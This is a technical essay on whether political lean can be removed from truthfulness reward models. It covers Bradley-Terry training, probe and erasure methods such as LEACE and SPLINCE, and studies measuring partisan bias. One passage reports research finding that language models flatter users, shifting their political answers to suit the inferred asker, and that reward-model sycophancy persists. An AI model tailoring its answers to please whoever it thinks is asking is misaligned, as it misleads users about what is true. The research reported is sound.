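# Can truth-tracking features be separated from ideological features inside reward models?

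## Reward models and the political lean found in truthfulness training

A reward model takes a piece of text, usually a question and an answer, and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models late in training. The language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback because the scores stand in for the judgments of human raters. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several finished answers.

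A language model trained this way tends to produce outputs that its reward model scores highly, including ones nobody meant to reward. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only on true and false statements, very few of them political, and found that most of these models scored left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants a language model to be both accurate and even-handed. It also raises the technical question of whether a developer can remove the lean without making the model worse at telling true from false.

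### How a reward model arrives at its score

The training data are pairs. For each prompt x there is a better answer and a worse one, as chosen by a human rater or fixed by the dataset. To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives, the probability that answer i beats answer j depends only on the difference between their scores:

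P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training then minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ( r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) ).

If the better answer already scores far above the worse one, the loss is close to zero and the training step changes little. If the worse answer scores higher, the loss is large, and the step raises the better answer's score relative to the worse one's. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 2.3 has no meaning on its own.

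The loss also does not directly constrain the scores of texts unlike the training pairs. A model trained on statements about rivers and museums will still score a statement about abortion, and that score will depend on whatever the model learned during training.

Most of what it has picked up comes from earlier training, because developers build a reward model out of a language model that has already processed a very large body of text. Each layer of such a model represents a text as a hidden state, a vector h of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A language model turns its final hidden state into a prediction of the next word. For a reward model, the developer replaces that output with a reward head, a single linear layer that computes

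r = w·h + b,

where w is a vector of learned weights and b a constant. The reward therefore measures how far a text lies along one particular line in the space of hidden states, the line along which w points.

Researchers call such a line a direction when a property such as truth or partisanship varies along it. They usually find one with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the property off hidden states. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gives an example from a text-generating model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers ran 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress through the model and, at each of its 32 layers, trained a logistic regression to predict partisan identity from the hidden states. Each probe's weights form a vector of 4,096 numbers. The dot product of a hidden state with this vector is a partisan score, positive for Republican-leaning text and negative for Democratic-leaning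 text. The scores for Republican and Democratic tweets were well separated.

With a linear head, it is easy to write down what a political lean amounts to. Call the partisan gap the mean reward for left-leaning statements minus the mean reward for right-leaning statements on the same topics. If m_L and m_R are the mean hidden states of the two groups, the constant b cancels and

partisan gap = w·(m_L − m_R).

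A gap appears whenever w is not perpendicular to the difference between the average left-leaning text and the average right-leaning one. The formula doesn't show whether the head uses partisanship itself or something correlated with it, such as tone.

Concept erasure means changing hidden states so that a probe can no longer detect a chosen property in them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests a related operation, "probe-nulling", on reward models with non-political biases. Entanglement means that changing one property inside a model also changes another. For example, if the truth direction and the partisan direction overlap, pushing a hidden state along one also moves it along the other.

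### Partisan opinions and partisan facts

"Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" is a left-leaning statement. Its right-leaning counterpart is that such leave should be voluntary and up to employers. Neither has an agreed truth value, since people who accept all the same facts about family leave can still disagree because they weigh the interests of parents, employers and taxpayers differently. The statement that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming also divides the parties, at least in the United States, but it is true, and a reward model trained for truthfulness ought to score it above its denial.

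A partisan gap in a truthfulness reward model's scores means different things for opinions and factual claims. Pure opinions are neither true nor false, so if the model scores one side's opinions higher, the extra reward is not for truth, and closing the gap would not by itself make the model misclassify anything. With factual claims that one side favours, accurate scoring may itself produce a gap, and forcing the two sides to the same average could then mean lowering the scores of true statements.

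Many political sentences mix factual claims with ideology. "Universal basic income discourages work and creates dependency on government assistance" reads as a policy stance, but economists can study whether a basic income discourages work. The same is true of the claim that investment in clean energy will create jobs. Both examples come from the dataset Fulay and colleagues used to measure the political lean.

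*An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a Manifund grant page by the computational social scientist David Rozado, draws a similar distinction with two measures for text-generating models. Viewpoint preference (VP) is the tendency to favour certain views or people regardless of accuracy. Epistemic integrity (EI) covers factual recall, even-handed weighing of evidence and well-calibrated forecasts. Rozado notes that a US executive order of July 2025 demands both neutrality and truth-seeking from AI systems used by government without explaining what to do when they conflict. He handles such conflicts by defining ideological bias as VP × (1 − EI), so that a system with perfect epistemic integrity has zero bias however strongly it favours one side. This works tolerably for factual claims but seems wrong for opinions, since a model could get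 every fact right and still reward one side's values, and its bias score would still be zero.

### The lean in reward models trained on facts

Fulay and colleagues, at MIT's Center for Constructive Communication, started from an earlier finding that text-generating models lean somewhat to the right before fine-tuning and to the left afterwards. Fine-tuning usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it is hard to know which of the three causes the shift. The group therefore looked first at ordinary reward models, which are trained on human preferences, and then trained their own on truthfulness alone.

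The ordinary reward models were three open models, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects. All three scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and the lean increased with model size. The models also differ in training data and method, so size is only one possible explanation for the differences in lean.

For the truthfulness reward models the group used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, a varied set of questions written to draw out false answers. Standing before a mirror and saying "Bloody Mary" three times, one sees one's reflection (true) or summons Bloody Mary (false).
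- FEVER, statements about people, films and other entities drawn from Wikipedia.
- SciQ, science questions. The ozone layer protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation (true) or from pollution (false).
- A set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that the group generated with GPT-4 and Gemini. On inspecting several hundred, they judged 90 to 95% to be objectively true or false.

The first three datasets pair each true answer with a false answer to the same question or about the same subject. The generated statements have no such matches, so the group paired them at random. For example, a true statement about the British Museum might be paired with a false one about the Danube.

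The group started with three Pythia base models, chosen because their pretraining text is public. The models had 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and none had received any preference training. The group trained all the weights of the smallest model and adapted the two larger ones with LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of added weights. In every case, training could change the hidden states as well as the reward head, which matters for any attempt to repair the head alone. The group trained each model size on each of four datasets, and ran each of these twelve combinations on five different splits of the data.

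Left-leaning statements received a higher average reward than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 cases, and the lean usually grew with model size. In MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias*, Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, says he was "quite surprised" that the lean persisted on supposedly objective data. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist outside the project, suggests in the same article that language models "learn entangled representations that are difficult to interpret and disentangle". Kim's suggestion is a conjecture about the models' internals, since the experiment measured only their scores.

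### The statements used to measure it

Everything above depends on the test set, TwinViews-13k, which the group made because existing collections of paired political statements were too small. It holds 13,855 pairs, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated all the pairs, fifty at a time.

To check the statements, two members of the group read random samples and found that every one they read took a political position from the intended side. The group also had language models label the statements. Gemma-2B-instruct gave left-leaning statements a mean probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. A few of the odd cases were right-leaning positions in left-leaning language, such as a defence of school choice phrased in terms of parents' freedom and values. So the labels are mostly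 sound, though the right-leaning statements are less distinctly right-leaning, at least by Gemma's ratings.

It is harder to confirm that the paired statements match in style. Fulay and colleagues write that they instructed the model to keep the two statements as similar as possible in style and length, but the prompt printed in their appendix only asks for left- and right-leaning pairs with a topic. In the sample they publish, several right-leaning statements oppose something the left-leaning partner proposes, for example by saying that subsidies "distort the market", that regulations need reducing, or that spending on public transport "should be minimized". A reward model that scores negative wording slightly lower would show a left lean on such pairs even if it did not represent politics at all. Many of the pairs are also near-repeats of one another, so the dataset has fewer independent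 observations than pairs.

The published sample consists mostly of policy opinions, so the models' accuracy alone cannot explain the lean on this material. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the same models would score factual claims that favour one party.

### Which topics carry the lean

To break the lean down by topic, the group ran two linear regressions, one for the ordinary reward models and one for the truthfulness models. Each predicts a statement's reward from the model, the topic, the statement's political side, and the interaction between topic and side. A negative coefficient means left-leaning statements score higher, which is the opposite of the sign convention used for the partisan gap.

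The main effect of political side is −0.516 for ordinary reward models (standard error 0.139) and −0.050 for truthfulness reward models (standard error 0.014). Both coefficients are clearly different from zero, but reward models do not share a scale, so the ratio between them should not be used to estimate how much truthfulness training reduces bias. For the same reason, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), who tested 27 models for social bias in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, declined to compare score margins between models and instead used the share of pairs in which a model prefers one side. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 0.050 corresponds to a slight preference of about 51 to 49. An optimiser that trains a language model against the reward could still exploit a preference this small if it is consistent.

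The published topic coefficients are adjustments to the main effect, so the net lean on a topic is the sum of the two. For taxation, the adjustment is +0.641 in ordinary reward models and +0.081 in truthfulness reward models. Adding the main effects gives +0.125 and +0.031, a net preference for the right-leaning statement in both. The table gives this sum for all fifteen topics in Fulay and colleagues' regression.

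| Topic | Truthfulness reward models | Ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.232 | −0.669 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 | −0.538 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 | −0.860 |
| Immigration | −0.101 | −0.349 |
| Income inequality | −0.072 | −0.383 |
| Climate change | −0.066 | −1.371 |
| Gun control | −0.045 | −0.715 |
| Infrastructure | −0.037 | −1.082 |
| Minimum wage | −0.014 | −0.599 |
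| Animal rights | −0.013 | −1.359 |
| Higher education | +0.013 | −0.873 |
| Healthcare | +0.017 | −0.544 |
| Education | +0.023 | −0.411 |
| Taxation | +0.031 | +0.125 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 | −0.483 |

*Net difference in reward, main effect plus topic adjustment. Negative: left-leaning statements score higher. The sums have no published standard errors, and the smallest may not differ from zero.*

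Ordinary reward models lean left on every topic except taxation. The truthfulness models lean left on ten topics and right on five, including a strong rightward lean on the death penalty. Averaging over topics hides these opposing leans. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a similar problem with stereotypes, where near-zero totals concealed opposite biases for different social groups.

If the truthfulness models leaned left because the facts sometimes favour the left, we would expect the lean to be largest on climate change. Climate does have the largest gap in ordinary reward models. In the truthfulness models, however, its gap is middling, and the adjustment for climate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their largest gap is on labor unions, where much of the argument is about whose interests should count. This is some evidence against the idea that the lean is simply good factual judgment,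 but it is weak because most climate statements in a set like TwinViews probably concern policy rather than science.

### Two controls and what they leave open

The group found little political content in the truthfulness datasets, though such content would be the simplest explanation for the lean. They had GPT-4 generate keywords for a list of political topics, searched the datasets for them, and read every hit. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, and less than 1% of each of the other datasets did. SciQ had 35 examples on climate change and FEVER had ten on politicians, most of them plainly factual. A second search, using GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little. The group removed the political content found in the first search before training, so the 11 of 12 result comes from the cleaned datasets.

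That rules out explicit political content as the main cause, but not subtler links. A base model has learned how people talk about science, medicine and expertise, so training it to reward textbook statements may also teach it to reward whatever it associates with textbooks, including the politics of people who write like them. A keyword search of the fine-tuning data would not detect this. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared ten reward models and found that their values differ depending on the underlying language model, which gives some reason to suspect that the base model contributes to the lean. All twelve of Fulay and colleagues' cases are built on a single model family, Pythia.

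The second control tests whether style explains the lean. If words like "no" and "not" are more common both in false statements and in right-leaning ones, a reward model might score right-leaning statements lower because of their wording. The group trained a simple naive Bayes classifier on each truthfulness dataset and applied it to TwinViews. The classifier uses only counts of single words and runs of two or three words, so any political lean it shows must come from wording. When trained on the generated facts, it leaned the same way as the neural reward models, and Fulay and colleagues accept that style is the most likely explanation there. For the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the reward models.

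So one of the four datasets, which accounts for three of the twelve cases, isn't evidence of anything deeper than wording. For the other nine cases, the control is useful but limited, because a word-counting model can carry over a pattern only if the same words appear in both the truthfulness data and the political statements. FEVER's falsehoods are full of phrases like "incapable of" and "refused to", while right-leaning TwinViews statements have "undermine" and "discourages". A neural model can treat all of these as negative, but a word-counting model has no way to connect them. The control could miss tone, register and degree of confidence in the same way.

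A third control is missing, arguably the most important one here. Fulay and colleagues did not train the same Pythia models on another non-political task, such as telling formal sentences from informal ones, or on the same statements with shuffled labels. Without that comparison, one cannot tell whether training for truth produces the lean or whether almost any fine-tuning of these base models would. They leave it to future research whether optimising for truth produces more or less bias than other objectives. They also acknowledge that their reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets rather than truth itself.

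### Work since 2024

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the truthfulness experiment on any model. The largest model in the experiment had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and it is unknown whether the political lean keeps growing with size in larger models.

The closest later study, Yang's *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), tested seven ordinary reward models. Each model scored the answer options to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, and Yang converted the scores into a distribution over the options and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.83 for political parties. But the best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which a simple left lean would not predict.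 Fulay and colleagues had found such a lean in one of the seven models, UltraRM. Both results can hold because the studies measure different things. TwinViews forces a choice between two sides, while Yang's measure compares a model's scores with a group's whole distribution of answers, so a model whose scores differ little between options will be closest to whichever group is most divided. Yang also stresses that these questions have no correct answers, so the study does not directly address truthfulness.

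The left lean is easier to reproduce in text-generating models, but it has become harder to interpret. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) finds it in all six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same models moved sharply to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, so part of the lean may come from models adjusting their answers to suit whoever they assume is asking. Rozado has reported results from thirty models on his Manifund page. The models' judgments of a text showed a modest left-leaning asymmetry when only the politics of its author changed, and this asymmetry shrank as models became more capable. The asymmetry was larger when the evidence itself had a political frame, and it did not shrink in the same way. A reward model trained for truthfulness might show either pattern, or neither.

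*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single opaque score with a weighted sum of separately judged criteria, including accuracy, liberal argument and conservative argument. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative argument moved the trained language models to the right, even on topics absent from training, with little effect on how harmful their answers were. This shows that a developer can keep accuracy and ideology separate in the definition of a reward. It is still an open question whether they can be separated inside a truthfulness reward model, which has only w and h and no such labelled parts.

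There are four competing views on whether truth-tracking features can be separated from ideological ones in reward models. The first is that ideology occupies its own directions, so a developer can project it out of the reward after training. The second is that the separation has to happen during training, using counterfactual pairs, which are texts that differ in one property but match in every other respect that matters. The third is that truth and ideology are entangled in the model, and removing one damages the other. The fourth is that the correlation between them is partly genuine, and a developer should not try to erase all of it.

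## The view that ideology can be projected out of the reward

On this view, the political lean of a truthfulness reward model is a separable part of its score. If the model represents political perspective along a direction in its hidden states, and the reward is a weighted sum of those hidden states, then removing that direction removes the lean. A developer can do this with texts labelled left and right and some linear algebra, without a new training run, and most of the reward stays the same.

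### Political perspective as a direction

The evidence that models represent political perspective almost linearly comes from text-generating models. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open chat models (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters) to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians. Each politician had a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from voting records on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). To predict these scores, the researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head, one of the small units in a layer that pass information between words. For politicians it had not seen, the best probe in Llama 2 produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.854 with their ranking by DW-NOMINATE score.

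A high correlation doesn't show that a representation is linear, because a more flexible probe might do better. Kim and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on the same heads. The best of these reached correlations of 0.855 in Llama 2, 0.872 in Vicuna (against 0.861 for the linear probe) and 0.838 in Mistral (against 0.846). With shuffled scores, the linear probes reached only about 0.15, so they weren't simply fitting whatever labels they received. Without further training, the same probes ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. Adding the probes' directions to the activations while the models wrote essays moved the essays left or right, more reliably on immigration and abortion than on trust in science.

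These prompts contained little more than a politician's name, so the probes detect whose voice the model is about to adopt. A reward model instead reads a finished statement. The probes on congressional tweets from Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), which *The Neutral Mask* reused, are closer to that task. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher on the partisan direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time.

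None of these is a reward model, but developers build reward models from such language models, so a similar direction probably exists in truthfulness reward models too. This inference would be easy to check.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) applied the approach of Kim and colleagues to newer models with one change. It steers along the difference between the average liberal and average conservative activations instead of along the probe's weights. These two directions can be quite different, and the choice between them matters a great deal for erasure.

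### From repeated projection to LEACE

The simplest way to erase a property is to train a linear probe for it and remove whatever the probe responds to. If v is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, then

h → h − (v·h) v

leaves a hidden state with no component along v. Mathematicians call the set of vectors perpendicular to v its null space, hence the name null-space projection. The old probe now returns the same value for every text, but a freshly trained probe can often find the property again along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats the procedure until new probes do no better than chance. Each round takes out another direction, along with anything else the model represents there. Their later method, R-LACE (2022), searches for a single projection instead. It sets up a contest between a classifier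 that tries to predict the property and a projection that makes the best possible classifier do as badly as possible.

Tam's results show why one round of projection may not be enough. Removing the component along the probe's weights made the model's description of Bernie Sanders neutral, but the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam also found that the plain difference between the Republican and Democratic means separates the tweets 71.5% of the time, against 94.5% for the trained probe, and takes this gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. That may be right, but the same gap can appear with a single dimension when hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, because a good probe gives less weight to the noisy ones.

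Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor of a property can beat a constant guess if and only if all the groups have the same mean hidden state. An eraser therefore has to remove the differences between the group means. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean, so for any convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, its average loss is at least what it would be if every text sat at its group's mean. If the means are equal, the predictor would give every text the same output in that case, so it can't beat the best constant guess. If the means differ, some linear predictor can use the difference to do better.

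So the direction to remove is d = m_L − m_R, the difference between the mean left-leaning and the mean right-leaning hidden state. Tam's intervention removed the probe's weight direction, which is not the same as d because the two separate the tweets differently. The party means therefore still differed at that layer, and by the theorem a new linear probe could have recovered the party. The remaining lean in some outputs may also have other causes, but it is not evidence that linear erasure fails, because the intervention did not achieve linear erasure.

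LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the means while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ),

where μ is the mean of all hidden states, W is a whitening matrix (the inverse square root of their covariance matrix Σ), W⁺ undoes the whitening, and P is a perpendicular projection. The computation goes as follows:

1. Subtract the mean and multiply by W. Every direction now has variance one, and no two are correlated.
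2. Find the component that lies along the whitened difference between the groups.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from the original hidden state.

With only two groups, and provided Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

The fraction measures how partisan a text is, using the weights Σ⁻¹d of a probe that accounts for noisy directions. LEACE then subtracts a multiple of d. Earlier methods measured and subtracted along the same direction, which generally distorts the hidden states more.

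The guarantee covers linear predictors only, so a nonlinear probe may still recover a text's politics. If the left-leaning statements in the fitting set are true more often than the right-leaning ones, equalizing the two groups' means also removes part of a real difference in truth, so the result depends on which texts are used.

### Erasing from the hidden state and editing the head

In a reward model with a linear head, the erasure comes down to changing a single vector. LEACE is a linear map plus a constant, r(h) = A h + c, so the new reward is

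w·(A h + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + constant.

Projecting the hidden state thus gives the same scores as leaving it alone and replacing the head's weights w with w' = Aᵀw, apart from a constant that has no effect on comparisons. For two groups,

w' = w − Σ⁻¹d · (w·d) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

Multiplying this out gives w'·d = 0, so the partisan gap on the fitting texts is exactly zero. Among all heads with no gap on those texts, this one also changes the rewards least in mean square, because LEACE minimises every mean-square distance at once, including the one that measures only the change in reward.

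Projecting ideology out works however the lean arose, because everything that reaches the reward passes through the final hidden state, even if training changed the hidden states as well as the head. Kim and colleagues found that steering the later layers of their chat models hardly changed the text, but this isn't a problem here because a reward head reads the last layer directly.

If a developer edits only w, the hidden states still contain the partisan difference, and retraining the head could restore the gap. If the developer instead installs the projection itself, no linear head on top of it can have a gap on the fitting texts, even after retraining.

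An average gap of zero can still leave gaps on individual topics. In Fulay and colleagues' truthfulness models, opposite leans on different topics partly cancel, leaving an unweighted average lean of about 0.04 to the left across the fifteen topics. If the correction moved every topic equally, the leftward gap on labor unions would shrink only from 0.23 to 0.19, and the rightward gap on the death penalty would grow from 0.15 to 0.19. In the 2025 preprint *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that describing political opinion on a single axis can confound different concepts. They instead learn several political directions, on the premise that different dimensions don't overlap inside the model. A developer could likewise erase a separate left–right difference for each topic, but would then need to check how much truth-tracking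 information that also erased.

### What the projection costs in truth

A small example shows the drawback of projecting out ideology. Take hidden states with two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance one. Whitening then does nothing, and LEACE is an ordinary perpendicular projection. Let t = (1, 0) be the difference between the average true and the average false statement, and let g = (0.6, 0.8) be the difference between the average left-leaning and the average right-leaning statement. Both vectors have length one, and their cosine, which measures how closely their directions align, is 0.6. Suppose the reward head uses only the truth direction, so its weight vector is w = t.

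This head already has a partisan gap of w·g = 0.6, although it gives no weight to anything except the truth direction. Removing g gives

w' = w − (w·g) g = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

The partisan gap is now 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. The truth gap, w'·t, has fallen from 1 to 0.64, but much of that fall is a change of scale, because the head's length has also fallen, to 0.8. With identity covariance, the head's length equals the standard deviation of the reward, so the fair measure is truth signal per unit of length, which has fallen from 1 to 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. If rewards are roughly bell-shaped, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 79% of the time before the edit and about 73% afterwards.

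With a cosine of 0.2, the partisan direction is g = (0.2, 0.98) and the new head is about (0.96, −0.20). The truth signal per unit of length falls only to 0.98, and the true statement still scores higher almost 79% of the time. In general, the remaining signal is √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the truth and partisan directions after whitening, so at c = 0.9 it would be 0.44.

The first view depends heavily on the cosine between the truth and ideology directions, which no published study appears to report for a truthfulness reward model. If the cosine is small, projecting out one direction removes little of the truth signal, but small overlaps add up. Erasing fifteen mutually perpendicular topic directions, each with a cosine of 0.2 to truth, would leave √(1 − 15 × 0.04), or about 0.63, of the signal, a larger loss than from erasing the single direction with a cosine of 0.6.

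### Projections that worked on reward models, and one that failed

The closest experiments concern non-political biases. *One Bias After Another*, a Stanford paper, studies five finished reward models, four recent ones built on Llama or Qwen and an older one built on the text encoder DeBERTa. For each bias, it computes the difference between two group means in the final hidden state and removes the component along that difference. This method is cruder than LEACE because it skips the whitening, but like LEACE, it equalises the group means on the texts used to fit it.

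The test for length used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a padded version of the correct one. AllenAI's Llama-based model preferred the correct answer 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% when it was padded. After the projection, the figures were 82% and 76%. The DeBERTa model had relied on little besides length. It had preferred correct answers 84% of the time when they were padded and 50% when they were concise, and after the projection both figures were about 46%, slightly below chance.

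The uncertainty direction separated answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure" from direct ones. Such hedging had lowered the models' accuracy on correct answers by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the projection reduced this drop to less than two points in all five models. Results were less consistent for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 for the DeBERTa model but stayed at almost eight for the Skywork model built on Llama.

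To check for side effects, the researchers ran RewardBench 2, a general test of whether reward models choose the better answer. Mean accuracy fell from 70.1% without any correction to 69.3% with the length, position and uncertainty corrections combined. AllenAI's model lost the most, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%. The researchers' statistical test counted any loss smaller than five points as acceptable. That threshold is generous here, because removing a political lean equivalent to a preference of 51 to 49 may not justify losing two points of accuracy.

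The combined corrections also shrank the rewards, much as the projection shortened the head in the example above. In one Skywork model, the better answer's average lead over the worse one fell from 20.2 to 5.0, although the model's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The rankings barely change, but a developer who uses the scores to train a language model would have to rescale them.

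The results were different for sycophancy, where the user's message included a suggestion, "I think the answer is X", and the direction separated answers that agreed with it from answers that didn't. On the BigBench questions, wrong suggestions had led Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to err in 36.5% of the cases it would otherwise have got right, and the projection cut this to 16%. But correct suggestions had fixed 57% of the model's own errors, and this fell to 17%. On mathematics questions, AllenAI's model got worse on both counts, with false agreement rising from 76% to 89% and correct agreement falling from 96% to 28%. The researchers conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals. That is plausible, since a user's opinion is often evidence about the answer, and a model that can't detect agreement can't use that evidence.

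A less prominent experiment had mixed results. The researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well each model's preferred label correlated with whether the model had got the question right. The full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork model built on Llama. At half strength, the projection raised the correlation to 0.33 in the Qwen model and left it at 0.35 in the Llama model. Evidently, a feature that is mostly noise in one reward model can be mostly informative in another.

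### Which case partisanship resembles

Partisanship resembles length in ways that give some hope of projecting it out. Both are properties of the statement itself, while sycophancy depends on how the answer relates to the user's message. One can pad an answer without making it false, and one can likewise write left- and right-leaning opinions that don't disagree on facts. A direction fitted on such pairs need not have much to do with truth, and the strong linear results for political perspective suggest that a projection would remove most of the partisan signal.

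Factual claims look more like sycophancy. A reward model that can't judge a claim directly may use its political slant as a clue, because one side made more of the true claims on that subject in the model's pretraining text. Such a clue is unfair to individual statements, but removing it might lower average accuracy. *One Bias After Another* lists fairness among the abstract concepts likely to resist linear correction, but does not test fairness.

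Many right-leaning TwinViews statements are worded as opposition to something, which probably puts some negation into the difference between the two means. A truthfulness reward model needs to respond to negation, since adding "not" to a true statement usually makes it false. Projecting out the TwinViews difference could therefore damage truth-tracking even if partisanship had no overlap with truth. Using pairs in which each side proposes and opposes equally often would reduce this risk.

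Ideology seems most comparable to verbal confidence, which is partly nuisance and partly information, in proportions that vary from model to model. If so, success in projecting ideology out of one truthfulness reward model would be weak evidence that the method will work on another, and a partial projection might do better than a full one.

### Choosing how much to remove

BiasReducer, a method from September 2026, makes the strength of the correction adjustable and edits nothing except the reward head. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, first train a small network to detect named attributes, such as length or confidence, in the reward model's hidden states. For each attribute a, they compute C_a, the covariance between the hidden states and the detector's output, and then change the head to

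w(λ) = w − λ · (w·C_a) / (C_a·C_a + ε) · C_a,

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At λ = 1 this is almost exactly null-space projection along C_a. The researchers choose λ separately for each attribute. They take the value that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a fixed budget.

In the two-coordinate example, a partial edit can be attractive because the first part of the correction weakens the truth signal much less than the last. With a cosine of 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the head becomes (0.82, −0.24). Per unit of head length, the partisan gap falls from 0.6 to 0.35, while the truth signal falls only from 1 to 0.96. Removing the rest of the gap lowers the truth signal to 0.8.

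On five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of comparisons in which style conflicts with human preference, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. These gains exceeded those from fine-tuning the same models on altered data with an existing method. They are large for a change to one vector, though 50.8% on the style comparisons is still about chance. Single edits along the covariance C_a gained 6 to 16 points, while single edits along the vectors the researchers' network uses to reconstruct each attribute gained less than one point on every benchmark.

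BiasReducer's attributes include sycophancy, and the language models that Liu and colleagues trained against an edited reward model became less sycophantic. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average sycophancy rating was 0.03 with the edited reward and 0.11 with the original, with no loss of rated quality. These results don't show that the trade-off in *One Bias After Another* has gone away, because Liu and colleagues had another language model rate sycophancy as a whole and did not separately count how often the trained models agreed with users who were right.

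None of the edited attributes was political. To extend the method to political attributes, a developer would need a detector for partisanship and would have to set the accuracy budget on pairs of true and false statements. Liu and colleagues used general preference data, where stable scores for helpfulness or tone could mask a loss of truthfulness.

### Keeping the truth signal fixed

Defenders of projection have another reply to the worry about lost truth. LEACE takes no account of what the reward model is for. It minimises the change to the hidden states overall, and may shrink the truth difference along the way. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to prevent this. Their method, SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), looks for the smallest change that removes all covariance between the hidden states and the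 unwanted property while leaving their covariance with a chosen label exactly as it was. With truth as the label, the projection A has to satisfy

A d = 0 and A t = t,

where t is again the difference between the average true and the average false statement.

In the example with a cosine of 0.6, SPLINCE turns the head into (1, −0.75), which keeps the truth gap at 1 and makes the partisan gap zero. This head is LEACE's (0.64, −0.48) multiplied by 1.5625, so the two rank every pair of statements identically. The truth signal per unit of length is 0.8 in both, because SPLINCE's larger truth gap comes with proportionally more noise.

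The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE matters when the head also responds to something else, such as tone. Suppose the original head gives truth and tone equal weight, and tone is perpendicular to both truth and ideology. After LEACE, the truth gap is 0.64 for every unit of weight on tone, while after SPLINCE it is still 1. A developer who keeps the trained head would then have good reason to prefer SPLINCE.

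Retraining the head without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) removes the advantage. Holstege and colleagues prove that new linear heads fitted this way after either projection make identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. An invertible linear map connects the two sets of projected hidden states, and the new head compensates for it. What the projection erases determines how much linear information about truth survives, and choosing what to preserve cannot recover the rest. With regularisation, the predictions can differ. Reward heads on large models would often need it, since a hidden state can have more dimensions than there are training pairs.

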